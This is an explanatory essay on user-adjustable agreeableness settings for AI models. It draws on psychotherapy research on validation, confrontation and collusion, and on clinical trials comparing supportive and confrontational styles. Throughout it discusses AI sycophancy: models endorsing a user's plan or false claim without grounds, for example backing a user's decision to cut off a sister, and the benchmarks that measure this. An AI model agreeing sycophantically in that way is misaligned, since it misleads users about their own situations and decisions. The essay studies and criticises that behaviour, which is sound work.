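# User-Adjustable AI Agreeableness and the Clinical Evidence on Validation and Confrontation

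## Validation, agreement, challenge and collusion

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can answer the same message kindly or curtly, and it can go along with what the user says or dispute it. Some companies let users choose part of this. An agreeableness setting is any user control that changes how an assistant sounds, how readily it agrees, or both. Psychotherapists have worked for decades with a similar choice between telling clients that their reactions make sense and questioning what they believe and plan. They have run trials, recorded their sessions and written up cases that went wrong, so their work is a natural place to look for evidence on how such a setting might affect people. The two fields share many terms but often mean different things by them.

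### Four replies to one message

Take a user who writes that their sister missed their birthday, so they are cutting her off, and asks whether that is right. The message contains a feeling (hurt, and presumably anger) and a plan. Behind the plan there is probably also a belief, that the sister missed the day because she does not care. An assistant could send any of these replies:

- The validating reply: "That sounds painful. You were counting on her, and it makes sense that you're hurt and angry. What you do about her is up to you."
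- The agreeing reply: "Yes, you're right to cut her off. Someone who cared about you would have been there, and you deserve better."
- The warm challenge: "I'm sorry, that must have stung. But I don't think one missed birthday is enough reason to cut her off. Do you know why she missed it? I'd ask her first."
- The attack: "You're being childish. Nobody sane drops a sister over a birthday, and if this is how you treat people, no wonder she stayed away."

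Validation means telling a person that their feeling or reaction makes sense in their situation. The idea owes much to Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) tested a minimal form of validation based on Linehan's definition. In the experiment, 126 students listened to a story about being rejected and rated their emotions. They then read on a screen that either 90% of others (the validating condition) or only 10% (the invalidating condition) had reported the same strongest emotion as they had. Neither message endorsed anything the students believed or meant to do.

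Clinicians rely on that separation in much harder cases. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines validation as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, as distinct from agreeing or approving. The counsellors in *Exploring Counselor Practices and Risk Assessment in a Proactive Digital Intervention*, who talked with young people through Instagram, validated the distress behind suicidal feelings without validating suicide. One of them called wanting to "disappear" an understandable response to daily pain. *Exploring staff perceptions of the utility of clinician connections* (Burke, Kells and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 13 Irish clinicians after a seven-hour workshop. All of them named validation as the most useful part of the workshop, and one had learned to validate some part of an experience while disagreeing with the behaviour.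 These are the clinicians' own accounts, so they show that staff find the distinction usable, but not whether clients hear it the same way.

Some authors define validation more broadly. *Defining pain-validation* (Nicola, Correia and colleagues, 2022) defines validating feelings or behaviour as sanctioning a person's thoughts or actions as worthy of social acceptance and support. The agreeing reply would also count as validation under that definition. But for chronic pain, the paper describes validation more narrowly as believing that the pain is real for the patient, accepting how the patient expresses it, and communicating both. It notes that a doctor can do all of this regardless of what they decide about medication or fitness for work.

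Wording can also blur the line. In an experiment from *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, the validating therapist tells the client that their reactions seem "neither exaggerated nor arbitrary". This goes further than calling the reactions understandable, because it judges them to be in proportion when the therapist has heard only one side of the story. If an assistant told the birthday user "you're not overreacting", the user could easily take it as approval of the plan.

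### When agreement is a fault

Agreement means endorsing what a person believes, has done or intends to do, and there is nothing wrong with it when the person is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes genuine from sycophantic agreement by comparing the user's claim *c*, the model's answer *y* and the correct answer *y\**. Agreement is genuine when *y* = *c* = *y\** and sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**, as when a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees.

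No answer key exists for the sister's case, so the test there has to be whether the evidence supports the judgement. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 simulated conversations, includes a comparable case in which a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The missed deadline alone does not establish intent. A model fails if it points this out but then gives way when the user merely insists. It also fails if it refuses to change its view after the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to it. In the birthday case, the agreeing reply likewise goes beyond the evidence. It rests on a guess about the sister's feelings, much as the attack rests on a guess about the user's character. The agreeing reply would be much easier to defend if the user added that the sister stayed away deliberately, after years of insults.

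Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or affirm a user when that is not warranted. Researchers measure it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with factual errors, endorsing users' conduct in personal conflicts, supporting their existing political views, and failing to question how they frame a situation. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, add excessive or uncritical validation of a user's emotions. They distinguish this from empathy mainly by motive, since a human flatterer wants something and an empathic person wants to understand. That distinction is little help with software, which, as they acknowledge, has no such intentions.

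A test based only on the text of the reply seems more promising, and Pulipaka and colleagues supply one. They object that many evaluations treat any acknowledgement of feelings as suspect, which could push developers towards models that get the facts right but sound cold and dismissive. They call this the paternalism trap. In their example, a user insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply maintains that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. They therefore give each conversation two scores, one for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and one for whether it acknowledges the user's experience accurately and leaves decisions with the user.

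By these rules, the warm challenge does well on both acknowledgement and evidence. The agreeing reply fails on evidence. The attack fails on acknowledgement, and also on evidence because its blame goes far beyond anything in the message. The validating reply respects the user's feelings and choice but does not answer the user's direct question, which shows that validation without agreement can be a way of dodging.

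### Challenge, confrontation and collusion

Challenging someone means questioning one of their beliefs or plans by asking for evidence, offering another view or pointing out a discrepancy. The word "confrontation" has two senses.

In process research, the study of what happens inside therapy sessions, confrontation means drawing a client's attention to a discrepancy. *Confronting Patients* (Moeseneder, Figlioli and Caspar, 2017) describes discrepancies within the patient, between patient and therapist, and between the patient and the people around them. Confrontation can be very mild. One therapist interviewed for the paper would tell a patient with social phobia that he had a theory that the patient greatly feared rejection and also longed for company, and that he wanted the patient's opinion on it. *Impact of confrontations by therapists on impairment and utilization* (Möseneder, Ribeiro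 and colleagues, 2019) used the same meaning of confrontation to rate video recordings of 77 therapies. With the birthday user, such a confrontation might be: "You say you're done with her, but you're also asking me whether you should be."

In older American addiction treatment, "confrontation" meant something else. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) describes a range from frank feedback to screamed denunciations, ridicule and deliberate humiliation. It quotes a 1983 newspaper account in which a company's medical director told an executive who denied having a drinking problem to shut up and listen, saying that alcoholics are liars. The attack on the birthday user belongs to this tradition. Findings about confrontation in one sense can't be assumed to apply to the other, so it matters which one an author means.

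Therapists use "collusion" to mean a clinician's uncritical acceptance of an unreliable account, or support for a pattern that keeps the client's problem going. Medical usage is looser. *Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions* (Deliyanidis, Stiefel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 publications and found that most authors meant a secret agreement to withhold information, usually a prognosis. A minority kept the psychoanalytic meaning, an unconscious bond between people who share the same unresolved problem. The cases all involved avoidance. A doctor who agrees to an unjustified request for sick leave, for instance, avoids an awkward conversation.

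Collusion usually involves more than one bad answer. Suppose the birthday user was lonely and had already dropped a brother and two friends over similar lapses. A therapist who knew this and still supported the plan without questioning it would be colluding. An assistant that sees only a single message doesn't have this history, which is one reason to be careful about applying the term to AI.

### Tone and stance

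Tone is how warm, blunt or enthusiastic an assistant sounds. Stance is how readily it agrees with or disputes what the user says. The birthday replies fall on these two axes as follows.

| Reply | Tone | Stance on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Validating reply | Warm | Takes no side |
| Agreeing reply | Warm | Agrees |
| Warm challenge | Warm | Disputes |
| Attack | Hostile | Disputes |

The table leaves out cold agreement, such as "Yes. Cut her off." *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can also agree without praising or praise without agreeing. For example, an assistant could admire the user's self-respect and still advise against the plan.

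Experimenters already write instructions that treat tone and stance separately. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging assistant, which had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to participants' views. The prompts in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also have one heading for tone and another for the user's claims. But the separation is incomplete, because one prompt's "tone" section asks for warmth and then tells the model to avoid direct criticism, which limits what the model can dispute as well as how it sounds.

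Readers may also find it hard to tell validation from endorsement. According to *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a model can endorse a user's view of events, or their moral judgement of someone else, in the same warm language it would use to validate a feeling. The paper therefore proposes measuring soothing, reframing and endorsement separately.

A single slider from "collaborative" to "combative" would blur the distinctions between validation, agreement, challenge and collusion. The conversation analyst Charles Antaki arranged therapists' moves on a similar scale, with challenges and corrections towards the combative end and moves like restating the client's account at the cooperative end. But his scale ranks moves by their form, and a move with a cooperative form can still press a disagreement. In *Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance*, Guxholli, Voutilainen and Peräkylä (2021) counted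 117 collaborative moves in 18 recorded sessions, 32 of them in the middle of a disagreement. In one case, a patient had just rejected a reading of his dream as too abstract. While he searched for words, the therapist finished his sentence with evidence for an interpretation he had already disputed. The recordings cover only two therapist-patient pairs, so they can't establish how common this is, but they do show that a therapist can use a collaborative manner without conceding the point.

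If an assistant had this slider, the birthday replies would probably run from combative to collaborative in this order: the attack, the warm challenge, the validating reply and the agreeing reply. A user who found the assistant harsh and moved the slider toward collaborative would get a kinder manner and, a little further along, an assistant that backed the plan, when perhaps they only wanted the kindness. The slider also has no setting for cold agreement.

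### A five-level scale

Yu and Rau (2026) present a scale for grading validation in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. They use "validation" broadly to include taking the user's side. The last column of the table shows where the birthday replies fall on their scale.

| Level | Tone | Relation to the user's view | Birthday reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, critical | Corrective, challenging | Questions or criticises it | Warm challenge; attack |
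| 1, neutral | Restrained, impersonal | Neither supports nor opposes it | None |
| 2, affirmative | Polite, mildly warm | Validates it to a limited extent | Validating reply |
| 3, sycophantic | Strongly approving, praising | Sides with it and reinforces it | Agreeing reply |
| 4, hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, deferential | Fully endorses and glorifies it | None |

About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with a reply written by an AI model to fit one of the levels. They rated the replies on six statements, such as that the assistant was only telling them what they wanted to hear. Perceived sycophancy rose with the levels, most sharply between affirmative and sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence were highest at the neutral or affirmative level and fell beyond it. Warmth also mostly peaked at the affirmative level, except in personal conflicts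 about relationships, where it rose again for the most effusive replies. The birthday message is a conflict of that type. Yu and Rau also had ten AI models answer 20 real conflicts without style instructions, and the answers to personal conflicts scored as more sycophantic than those to work conflicts.

Yu and Rau's experiment is fairly good evidence that people dislike gushing, at least on paper. As a design for a setting, it has the same defect as the slider, because tone and stance rise together. Trust may have dropped at level 3 because the assistant took sides or because it praised too much, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The warm challenge has no level of its own and shares level 0 with the attack. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives some reason to think that the distinction between tone and stance matters. Its questionnaire data split into uncritical agreement,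 obsequiousness and excitement. People responded badly to obsequiousness, well to excitement, and neither well nor badly to uncritical agreement. Yu and Rau's six statements formed a single factor, possibly because their replies increased praise and partisanship together.

Which of these should a user be able to set? Suppose the birthday user has picked the warmest tone. The warm challenge and the agreeing reply both fit that choice, so someone has to decide which one the assistant sends. Another user might leave a standing instruction to always take their side, or to be as brutal as possible. A company could honour such an instruction in full, or it could keep a fixed limit, a behaviour that stays the same whatever the user's setting. For example, the assistant might never call a plan right without grounds, or never humiliate the person who is asking.

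## How therapists are taught to combine support with challenge

Therapists learn to support and challenge the same client, often within a few minutes, so a therapist who met the birthday user would not have to pick one of the four replies and keep to it. Motivational interviewing, cognitive therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy and schema therapy each have a procedure for this. They differ mostly on who should make the case against a client's belief, and how openly.

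### Motivational interviewing

The American psychologist William Miller developed motivational interviewing in the early 1980s, when many addiction counsellors still argued with their clients or shamed them. Miller and Rose write in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that it took shape in Bergen, Norway, where a group of young psychologists asked Miller to role-play how he would respond to their clients and kept stopping him to ask why he had said what he did.

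The method starts from ambivalence. Someone who drinks too much usually has reasons to stop and reasons to carry on. Change talk is anything the client says in favour of the change, such as "I can't keep turning up late." Sustain talk is anything in favour of staying the same, such as "It's the only thing that relaxes me." If the counsellor argues for stopping, the client will tend to argue for carrying on.

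Miller expected this to do harm because people are influenced by what they hear themselves say. He drew on two theories from social psychology. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people bring their beliefs into line with what they have said or done because inconsistency is uncomfortable. According to self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. On either theory, a counsellor who won every argument could still do harm, because the client would have spent the hour giving reasons to drink.

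The counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers back. When the client voices sustain talk, the counsellor reflects it with empathy and doesn't argue. The counsellor shows more interest in change talk and asks the client to say more about it. Miller and Rose divide change talk into desire ("I want to"), ability ("I could"), reasons ("I'd have more money"), need ("I have to") and commitment ("I will"). They regard the first four as preparation for commitment. Once the client seems motivated enough, the counsellor moves to a second phase and helps turn the motivation into a definite plan.

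The counsellor therefore has a stance, even if they never state it. This is fairly harmless with heavy drinking, where both people usually agree on what would be an improvement. It is more of a problem in the birthday case. Cutting off a sister is itself a change, and a counsellor who drew out only the user's doubts about it would be steering the user while appearing just to listen.

Miller and Rose are also unsure that clients change because they talk about changing. They doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would help anyone, and suspect that commitment talk may only signal a decision the client has already made privately. If so, dissonance explains less than Miller first thought, though the advice against arguing could still be sound.

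### Socratic questions

Cognitive therapists deal with the belief more directly. They treat it as a hypothesis and test it with the client by looking at the evidence and at other explanations. They call this guided discovery or collaborative empiricism, terms that the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy treats as parallel.

Therapists differ over what Socratic questions are for. Christine Padesky, a psychologist who trains cognitive therapists, raised the issue in a 1993 talk, "Socratic Questioning: Changing Minds or Guiding Discovery?", and returned to it 25 years later in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019). A passage quoted on a blog, a-n's *Dialogue*, contrasts therapists who set out to change distorted thinking with those who teach clients to evaluate their own thoughts. Therapists who have already decided that the client is wrong, and ask questions until the client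 gives in, are still just disagreeing with the client. To investigate, they have to accept that the client might be right.

Padesky's procedure has four stages. *Socratic Dialogue in Action-Packed CBT* (Mollick, 2021) describes the first, in which the client closes their eyes and relives a specific bad experience, and the therapist then asks for as much detail as possible. Next, the therapist listens with empathy, including for things that don't fit the client's belief. Then the therapist summarises what has come up. The training course *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT) Workshops by Christine Padesky* recommends written summaries in the client's exact words. Finally, the therapist asks the client to compare the summary with the belief. For the birthday user, the question might be, "How does all this fit with the idea that she doesn't care about you?"

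Gentle wording may also make people less likely to resist a challenge. For this reason, *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, which tested written feedback drafted with AI, phrased its challenges as invitations to inspect a thought rather than as direct corrections. There is little evidence for Socratic questioning itself. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) found signs that it reduces depression from one session to the next, but no research on how patients are doing when therapy ends.

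### One statement, two therapists

Suppose a client says: "I know I drink too much wine in the evenings, but I'd never sleep without it."

A counsellor using motivational interviewing might reflect the second half: "You need your sleep, and wine is what you've found that works." With nothing to argue against, the client qualifies it: "It gets me to sleep. Then I'm awake at four and useless at work." The counsellor reflects this too: "So it helps at eleven and makes things worse at four." "Yes," says the client, "and my boss has noticed. I can't go on like this." The counsellor asks what the client would like to do about it.

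A cognitive therapist might begin, "You could be right. When did you last go to bed without wine?" The client says it was in March, and they lay awake until two. The therapist asks about the night after that. "I had wine again, so I don't know," the client says. The therapist asks about nights with wine, and the client says they sleep well until four. "So there's one bad night without it, and a lot of nights that end at four," the therapist says. "What do you make of that?" The client supposes they haven't really tried going without it. The two agree that the client will keep a sleep diary.

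Both clients are more cooperative than real ones. The first could have answered "It's not that bad," and the counsellor would have had to reflect that as well. The motivational interviewer never addresses the belief that wine is the only way to sleep, so the client could decide to drink less and still hold it. The cognitive therapist tests that belief with a diary, which could also support it by showing that the client does sleep worse without wine.

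### Linehan's levels of validation

In dialectical behaviour therapy, therapists validate only what is valid. Swales and Heard explain that the therapist looks for the accurate parts of a client's emotions, thoughts, behaviour and goals, and confirms those. They also assume that every response contains something that makes sense, however dysfunctional it looks from outside, which makes the rule easier to follow.

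Linehan, in *Levels of Validation*, a training video, goes through six ways of doing this. The birthday user might hear them as follows.

| Level | What the therapist does | With the birthday user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | Listens, and asks what happened that day |
| 2 | Reflects back without judging | "She missed your birthday, and you've decided you're finished with her." |
| 3 | Says what the client has probably left unsaid | "I'd guess you felt that you don't matter to her." |
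| 4 | Shows that they understand the causes | "Your father used to forget too, so of course it hit hard." |
| 5 | Acknowledges what is valid | "Most people would be hurt if their sister missed their birthday." |
| 6 | Treats the client as an equal | "I've wanted to drop people when I was that angry. I'd still want to hear her side." |

Validation could turn into agreement when the therapist moves from level 4 to level 5. At level 4 the therapist explains a reaction by the client's history, and Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* notes that the behaviour need not be acceptable or effective. At level 5 the therapist affirms that the reaction is normal or correct. The user's hurt qualifies for level 5, but the belief that the sister doesn't care qualifies only for level 4 until someone finds out why she missed the day.

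Level 6 validation, however, can support challenge. Palo Alto University calls it radical genuineness and warns against being condescending or treating the client as fragile. A therapist who withheld an obvious question because the client seemed too fragile for it would arguably be failing to validate.

Right Decisions, a guidance site of the Scottish health service, gives an example much like the birthday case. Bill's friend did not phone as promised. Bill concluded that the friend no longer liked him, and harmed himself to reduce his anger. The therapist tells Bill that anyone would feel angry and let down if they thought a friend had snubbed them, then asks how he knew the snub was deliberate. Bill eventually suggests that the friend might have run out of credit or lost his phone. By saying "if they thought", the therapist validates the anger without accepting the reason for it. The therapist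 also acknowledges that Bill saw no other option at the time, and asks whether the skills he had been learning would have been worth trying first.

The same guidance describes Bill's judgement that only self-harm would help as valid, in that it made sense given what had worked for him before, but probably incorrect. But if every response has something valid in it, a therapist can always validate something, so the rule mainly governs which part they choose and on what grounds.

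Therapists teach a skill called "check the facts" alongside validation. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes clients who treat an emotion as proof, for example by concluding that someone did something wrong because they are angry with him. Checking the facts means separating the feeling from what happened before deciding what to do.

### Empathic confrontation in schema therapy

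Schema therapists mostly treat complex, long-standing problems such as personality disorders. They describe people as moving between "modes", which are states of mind with their own feelings, thoughts and habits. *Needs, Modes, and Stances* (Rafaeli and Rafaeli, 2024) recommends a different stance for each kind of mode. The therapist comforts a client in raw distress, and uses empathic confrontation with one who is coping by avoiding, giving in or overcompensating. When the client repeats a harsh inner voice, the therapist confronts the voice outright and takes the client's side against it. With a calm, reflective client, the therapist works on the problem alongside them. Rafaeli and Rafaeli doubt that any one stance suits every situation, which counts against an agreeableness setting that a user chooses once and leaves on.

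Empathic confrontation counts as confrontation in the sense used in process research, because the therapist points out a discrepancy between a habit's purpose and its current effect. The therapist expresses sympathy for the need behind the habit and the relief it brings, then describes the harm it does. *STAT*, a proposal for treating addiction, puts the empathy first because clients who feel criticised may retreat into avoidance. *Schema Therapy for Emotional Dysregulation* describes constantly switching between empathy and reality checks.

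Simpson and Navot (2023), in *Differentiating authentic versus pseudo vulnerability in therapeutic practice*, set out seven steps, with suggested wording for each:

1. Tell the client that a side of them is trying to say something important, but that the message is getting lost.
2. Explain how this way of coping began in childhood and how it helped then.
3. Point out that it now gets in the way of closeness.
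4. Admit to feeling frustrated by it, and to worrying that other people may react the same way.
5. Ask how the client feels and what they heard.
6. Express care for the vulnerable side underneath.
7. Plan together how the client can tell when it is safe to show that side.

The steps are for clients whose displays of helplessness or suffering are, in Simpson and Navot's view, a way of avoiding deeper feelings. They argue that ordinary comfort makes this worse. Their example is Serena, a 25-year-old who wanted the therapist to reassure her and answer lists of questions. Nothing the therapist gave was enough, and she became more dependent between sessions.

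They treat a bad reaction to confrontation as one sign that such a client's distress was not genuine, which is open to a serious objection. In another of their cases, a client called John describes a date on which he plainly demeaned the woman. When the therapist suggests looking at that side of him, John looks down and says that now even his therapist is telling him he is defective. Simpson and Navot read this as indirect anger. Perhaps it was, but a client whose therapist had been clumsy might say the same thing, and a therapist who always read it as anger would never discover a mistake. The old addiction counsellors had a similar problem when they took denial as proof of alcoholism. Simpson and Navot argue from theory and clinical experience, but they do ask clinicians to treat the modes as hypotheses.

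### How directly to dispute a belief

Therapists from different schools would respond differently to the birthday user's belief that the sister doesn't care. A motivational interviewer would not dispute it and would listen for doubts. A cognitive therapist would ask what else could explain the missed birthday. A dialectical behaviour therapist would validate the hurt and then suggest checking the facts. A schema therapist who knew that the user had dropped several people this way might point out the pattern directly: "I can see why you get out first. It protects you, but it keeps leaving you on your own."

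Even the schema therapist is blunt only about the user's own pattern, for which the therapist has evidence, and doesn't claim to know what the sister feels. An assistant could likewise be direct about what the conversation supports and tentative about people it has heard about only from the user.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the clients each method was built for. A drinker who is ambivalent about changing may resist when pushed, while even a lot of tactful listening may not change a habit that has lasted since childhood. Rafaeli and Rafaeli say it is still an open empirical question which stance works best with which state. Therapists also have weeks to let clients reach their own conclusions, but the birthday user asked a direct question and could find a string of Socratic questions frustrating.

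### Before, during and after a confrontation

All four approaches make the challenge depend on the relationship, the moment and how the client responds. Moeseneder and colleagues give the most detailed account of how therapists judge these things. They interviewed 15 therapists at a university clinic in Bern, ten experienced and five in training, who worked mainly in an integrative form of cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapists' ratings of how confronting they were, in the process-research sense, ranged from 10 to 70 on a scale from 1 to 100.

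Nearly all of the therapists wanted a secure relationship before confronting a patient, so that the patient would be less likely to hear the confrontation as a personal attack. With a shy or unsure patient, one therapist would start by pointing out what the patient did well. Another warned patients in the first four or five sessions, "I will hurt you, I will confront you." Some also wanted a specific reason for the confrontation, based on their understanding of the case, and a patient who was moderately emotionally aroused at the time. Palo Alto University similarly advises more validation early in treatment and less later.

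The therapists could then make the confrontation milder or stronger. A gentle voice, a friendly expression and showing faith in the patient softened it. Talking about the relationship between patient and therapist usually made it more intense. The therapists also varied how much control the patient had. Some offered the confrontation as a proposal that the patient could turn down. One instead started quickly, to leave the patient no time to reflect, which is hard to reconcile with Socratic questioning, since its purpose is to get clients to reflect.

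The therapists hoped that confrontation would lead to insight, and many thought that a successful one could strengthen the relationship by showing the therapist's honesty and confidence in the patient. The risks were that the patient would feel misunderstood, devalued or attacked, and might leave therapy. The therapists wanted the patient to think about the confrontation, even without agreeing, and they regarded hasty agreement, self-justification and changing the subject as bad signs. By that standard, a user who instantly accepts an assistant's criticism may not have taken it in.

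When a confrontation failed, the therapists tried to repair the damage in the same session or the next. They might apologise, explain what they had been trying to do, or ask whether the patient had felt hurt like this elsewhere. In the social phobia example, the patient dismisses the suggestion that he longs for company, saying that being with others isn't that important to him. The therapist apologises for misunderstanding but keeps the question open by asking how the patient would describe the two sides himself.

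Pressing on whether or not a client is ready can weaken the client's commitment to change. Miller wrote a manual that required therapists to give clients feedback and agree on a change plan within a single session. Miller and Rose report that among clients who later did badly, commitment to giving up drugs dropped during both steps.

The Bern interviews record what therapists believe about confrontation, and no patients were interviewed. The therapists volunteered, all worked at one clinic, and the data include an interview with one of the paper's authors, who co-founded its training programme. The reactions they take as signs of success are also hard to distinguish from those they take as signs of failure. A patient who falls silent may be reflecting or withdrawing, and the therapists treat irritation as useful disruption but anger as a warning. Moeseneder and colleagues acknowledge that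 this makes reactions difficult to classify, even for a therapist who can see the patient's face and follow up the next week. An assistant in a text chat usually has only the user's next message to go on, and the user may not send one.

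## Trials and experiments that compared therapist styles

The Bern therapists thought that a well-timed confrontation helps. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning clients to different styles of therapy, so that the groups start out alike on average and any later difference probably comes from the therapy. Few researchers have compared support with challenge this way, and most of those who have used very small groups or changed several other things at once. Others have run experiments with students or written scenarios, where they could control every word people received but learned much less about treatment.

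### Confrontational counselling for drinkers

The best-known trial is *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993). Miller, who developed motivational interviewing, and his colleagues offered a two-session "motivational checkup" to 42 problem drinkers (18 women and 24 men) and randomly assigned them to directive, confrontational counselling, client-centred counselling or a waiting list. Confrontation here is closer to its older sense in addiction treatment than to its sense in process research.

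Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year, and clients given an immediate checkup cut down more than those still waiting for one. Audiotapes confirmed that the counsellors behaved differently in the two styles, but the styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking.

Clients resisted significantly more during sessions when the therapist used a confrontational style. Clients were randomly assigned to a style, so the style probably caused the difference.

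Other authors often cite the trial for a different result. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. The correlation was large (*r* = .65), and its square means that the amount of confrontation statistically accounts for about 42% of the variation in later drinking. This does not prove that confrontation caused the drinking.

The trial randomized which style each client was assigned to, but not how much confrontation the client received. A counsellor told to confront will find more to confront in a client who denies everything, and even a client-centred counsellor may end up arguing with someone like that. Such clients might well have been drinking more a year later whatever anyone had told them. Confrontation and drinking would then be correlated because both depend on the client. Resistance also predicted heavier drinking at one year, and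 the same doubt applies to that finding.

The correlation itself is also uncertain. The coders rated several therapist behaviours and only one predicted drinking. The strongest of several correlations in a small sample tends to be an overestimate. Even if the correlation draws on all 42 clients, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about .43 to .80.

If confrontation did cause that much drinking, the clients assigned to the confrontational style should have drunk more than the others. Miller and colleagues found no such difference, which is weak evidence against a large effect. With about 14 clients in each group, they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was around one standard deviation, which would be very large for two sessions of counselling. The trial doesn't settle whether confrontation does drinkers lasting harm, but it gives much better evidence that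 confrontation makes them argue back.

### Turning resistance on and off

Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, had already shown something similar by another method. They first coded videotaped sessions and found that clients were more likely to resist just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to after the therapist supported them or helped the conversation along. As with the drinkers, this could have been simply because therapists teach and confront difficult clients more.

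Patterson and Forgatch therefore ran an ABAB experiment. In this design, a therapist treats one client in a baseline manner (A), deliberately changes the amount of teaching and confronting (B), and then repeats both steps. If the client's resistance rises and falls with these changes, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, even with only one client. They repeated the experiment with several clients, and the changes in the therapists' behaviour produced more resistance.

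Patterson and Forgatch used "confront" as a label for a type of remark in a session, which need not have involved accusing or shaming. Teaching, which is not hostile, had the same effect. Their subtitle calls this a paradox for the behaviour modifier, whose job is largely to teach. Patterson and Chamberlain (1994), in *A Functional-Analysis of Resistance During Parent Training Therapy*, reviewed a decade of research on therapists who train parents and likewise found that clients immediately resisted therapists' efforts to intervene, so a therapist who avoided everything clients resist would have very little to offer.

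The experiment measured only what clients did in the session, and a parent's reaction to advice there may not predict whether they try it at home. In the drinking trial, the confrontational style produced more resistance but no detectable difference in drinking. Similarly, an irritated reply to an assistant that disputes a plan would be poor evidence that the challenge had failed.

### Validation without the programme of change

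Dialectical behaviour therapy combines validation with work on changing behaviour, so researchers could find out what the work on change adds by leaving it out. Linehan and colleagues (2002) came close to doing this in *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step*. They randomly assigned 23 women who were dependent on heroin and met the criteria for borderline personality disorder to a year of either dialectical behaviour therapy or "comprehensive validation therapy", which used the main acceptance strategies from dialectical behaviour therapy. The validation group also took part in a 12-step mutual-help programme. All the women received a substitute opioid, and the researchers tested their urine three times a week.

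All 12 women in the validation group stayed for the whole year, compared with 7 of 11 (64%) in the dialectical behaviour therapy group. The groups were tiny, but if four dropouts had been distributed at random among the 23 women, all four would have been in the dialectical behaviour therapy group only about 4% of the time.

Drug tests showed that both groups cut their opiate use. The women in dialectical behaviour therapy kept it down until the end of treatment, but use in the validation group rose significantly over the last four months. The gap did not persist at follow-up four months after treatment ended, when 27% of urine samples from the dialectical group and 33% from the validation group tested positive. Psychiatric symptoms fell in both groups.

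The trial cannot show that validation keeps people in treatment or that only pressure to change gets them off drugs, because no group received validation alone or a 12-step programme alone. A 12-step group provides company, regular meetings and often a personal sponsor, any of which might have kept the women coming back. It also challenges its members a good deal, beginning with a first step in which they admit that they are powerless over the drug. Opiate use could have risen because validation was losing its effect or because the women had lost interest in the meetings. Dialectical behaviour therapy also includes a lot of validation, so the trial in effect compared two things that can be added to validation.

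The dropouts also make the drug results harder to interpret. If the women who left dialectical behaviour therapy were the heaviest users, and their samples were missing after they left, the remaining seven would look better than a group that had kept everyone.

Linehan and colleagues also checked the women's reports of opiate use against urine tests. Women in dialectical behaviour therapy reported their use significantly more accurately than those in the validation group. Perhaps the women in the validation group did not want to disappoint such an accepting therapist, or perhaps dialectical behaviour therapy had trained the others to keep better track. The result is a small piece of evidence against assuming that people are most truthful with the most accepting listener.

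### Arguing with delusions

Drinking and drug use are behaviours. For beliefs, the most direct comparisons come from work on delusions, which people hold with great conviction in spite of the evidence. Chadwick (1989), in *The measurement and modification of delusional behaviour*, describes the early experiments. In 1973 the psychologists Watts, Powell and Austin warned therapists about reactance, the tendency to hold on to a belief more firmly when someone pushes against it. To keep it to a minimum, they suggested four rules:

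- Begin with the beliefs that the client holds least strongly.
- Ask the client only to consider an alternative, and not to adopt it.
- Question the evidence for the belief, and leave the belief itself alone.
- Encourage the client to voice the arguments against it.

They tried this on two men who avoided company because they believed they looked feminine. On a scale from 0 to 4, one man's average conviction fell from 2.6 to 1.9 over six sessions, and the other's fell from 1.6 to 0.9. Relaxation training beforehand had not lowered their conviction, although Chadwick points out that it might have had a delayed effect.

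In 1978 Milton, Patwa and Hafner compared these rules with open argument. They randomly assigned 16 people who had held consistent delusions for at least five years to five weekly sessions of one approach or the other. In the confrontation group, the therapist started with the client's strongest beliefs and kept denying them, politely but firmly. The therapist also argued that clients must be mistaken, since otherwise they would not be in hospital. This was confrontation in the older sense of arguing, but without the abuse. In the "belief modification" group, the therapist followed the four rules and avoided disagreeing wherever possible. In both groups, the therapist changed the subject if the client became too agitated.

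Seven clients in each group completed all the measures. After the five sessions, conviction had dropped slightly in both groups, but neither drop was statistically significant. Six weeks later, it had fallen significantly in the modification group, and significantly more than in the confrontation group. Social anxiety fell significantly only in the confrontation group, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

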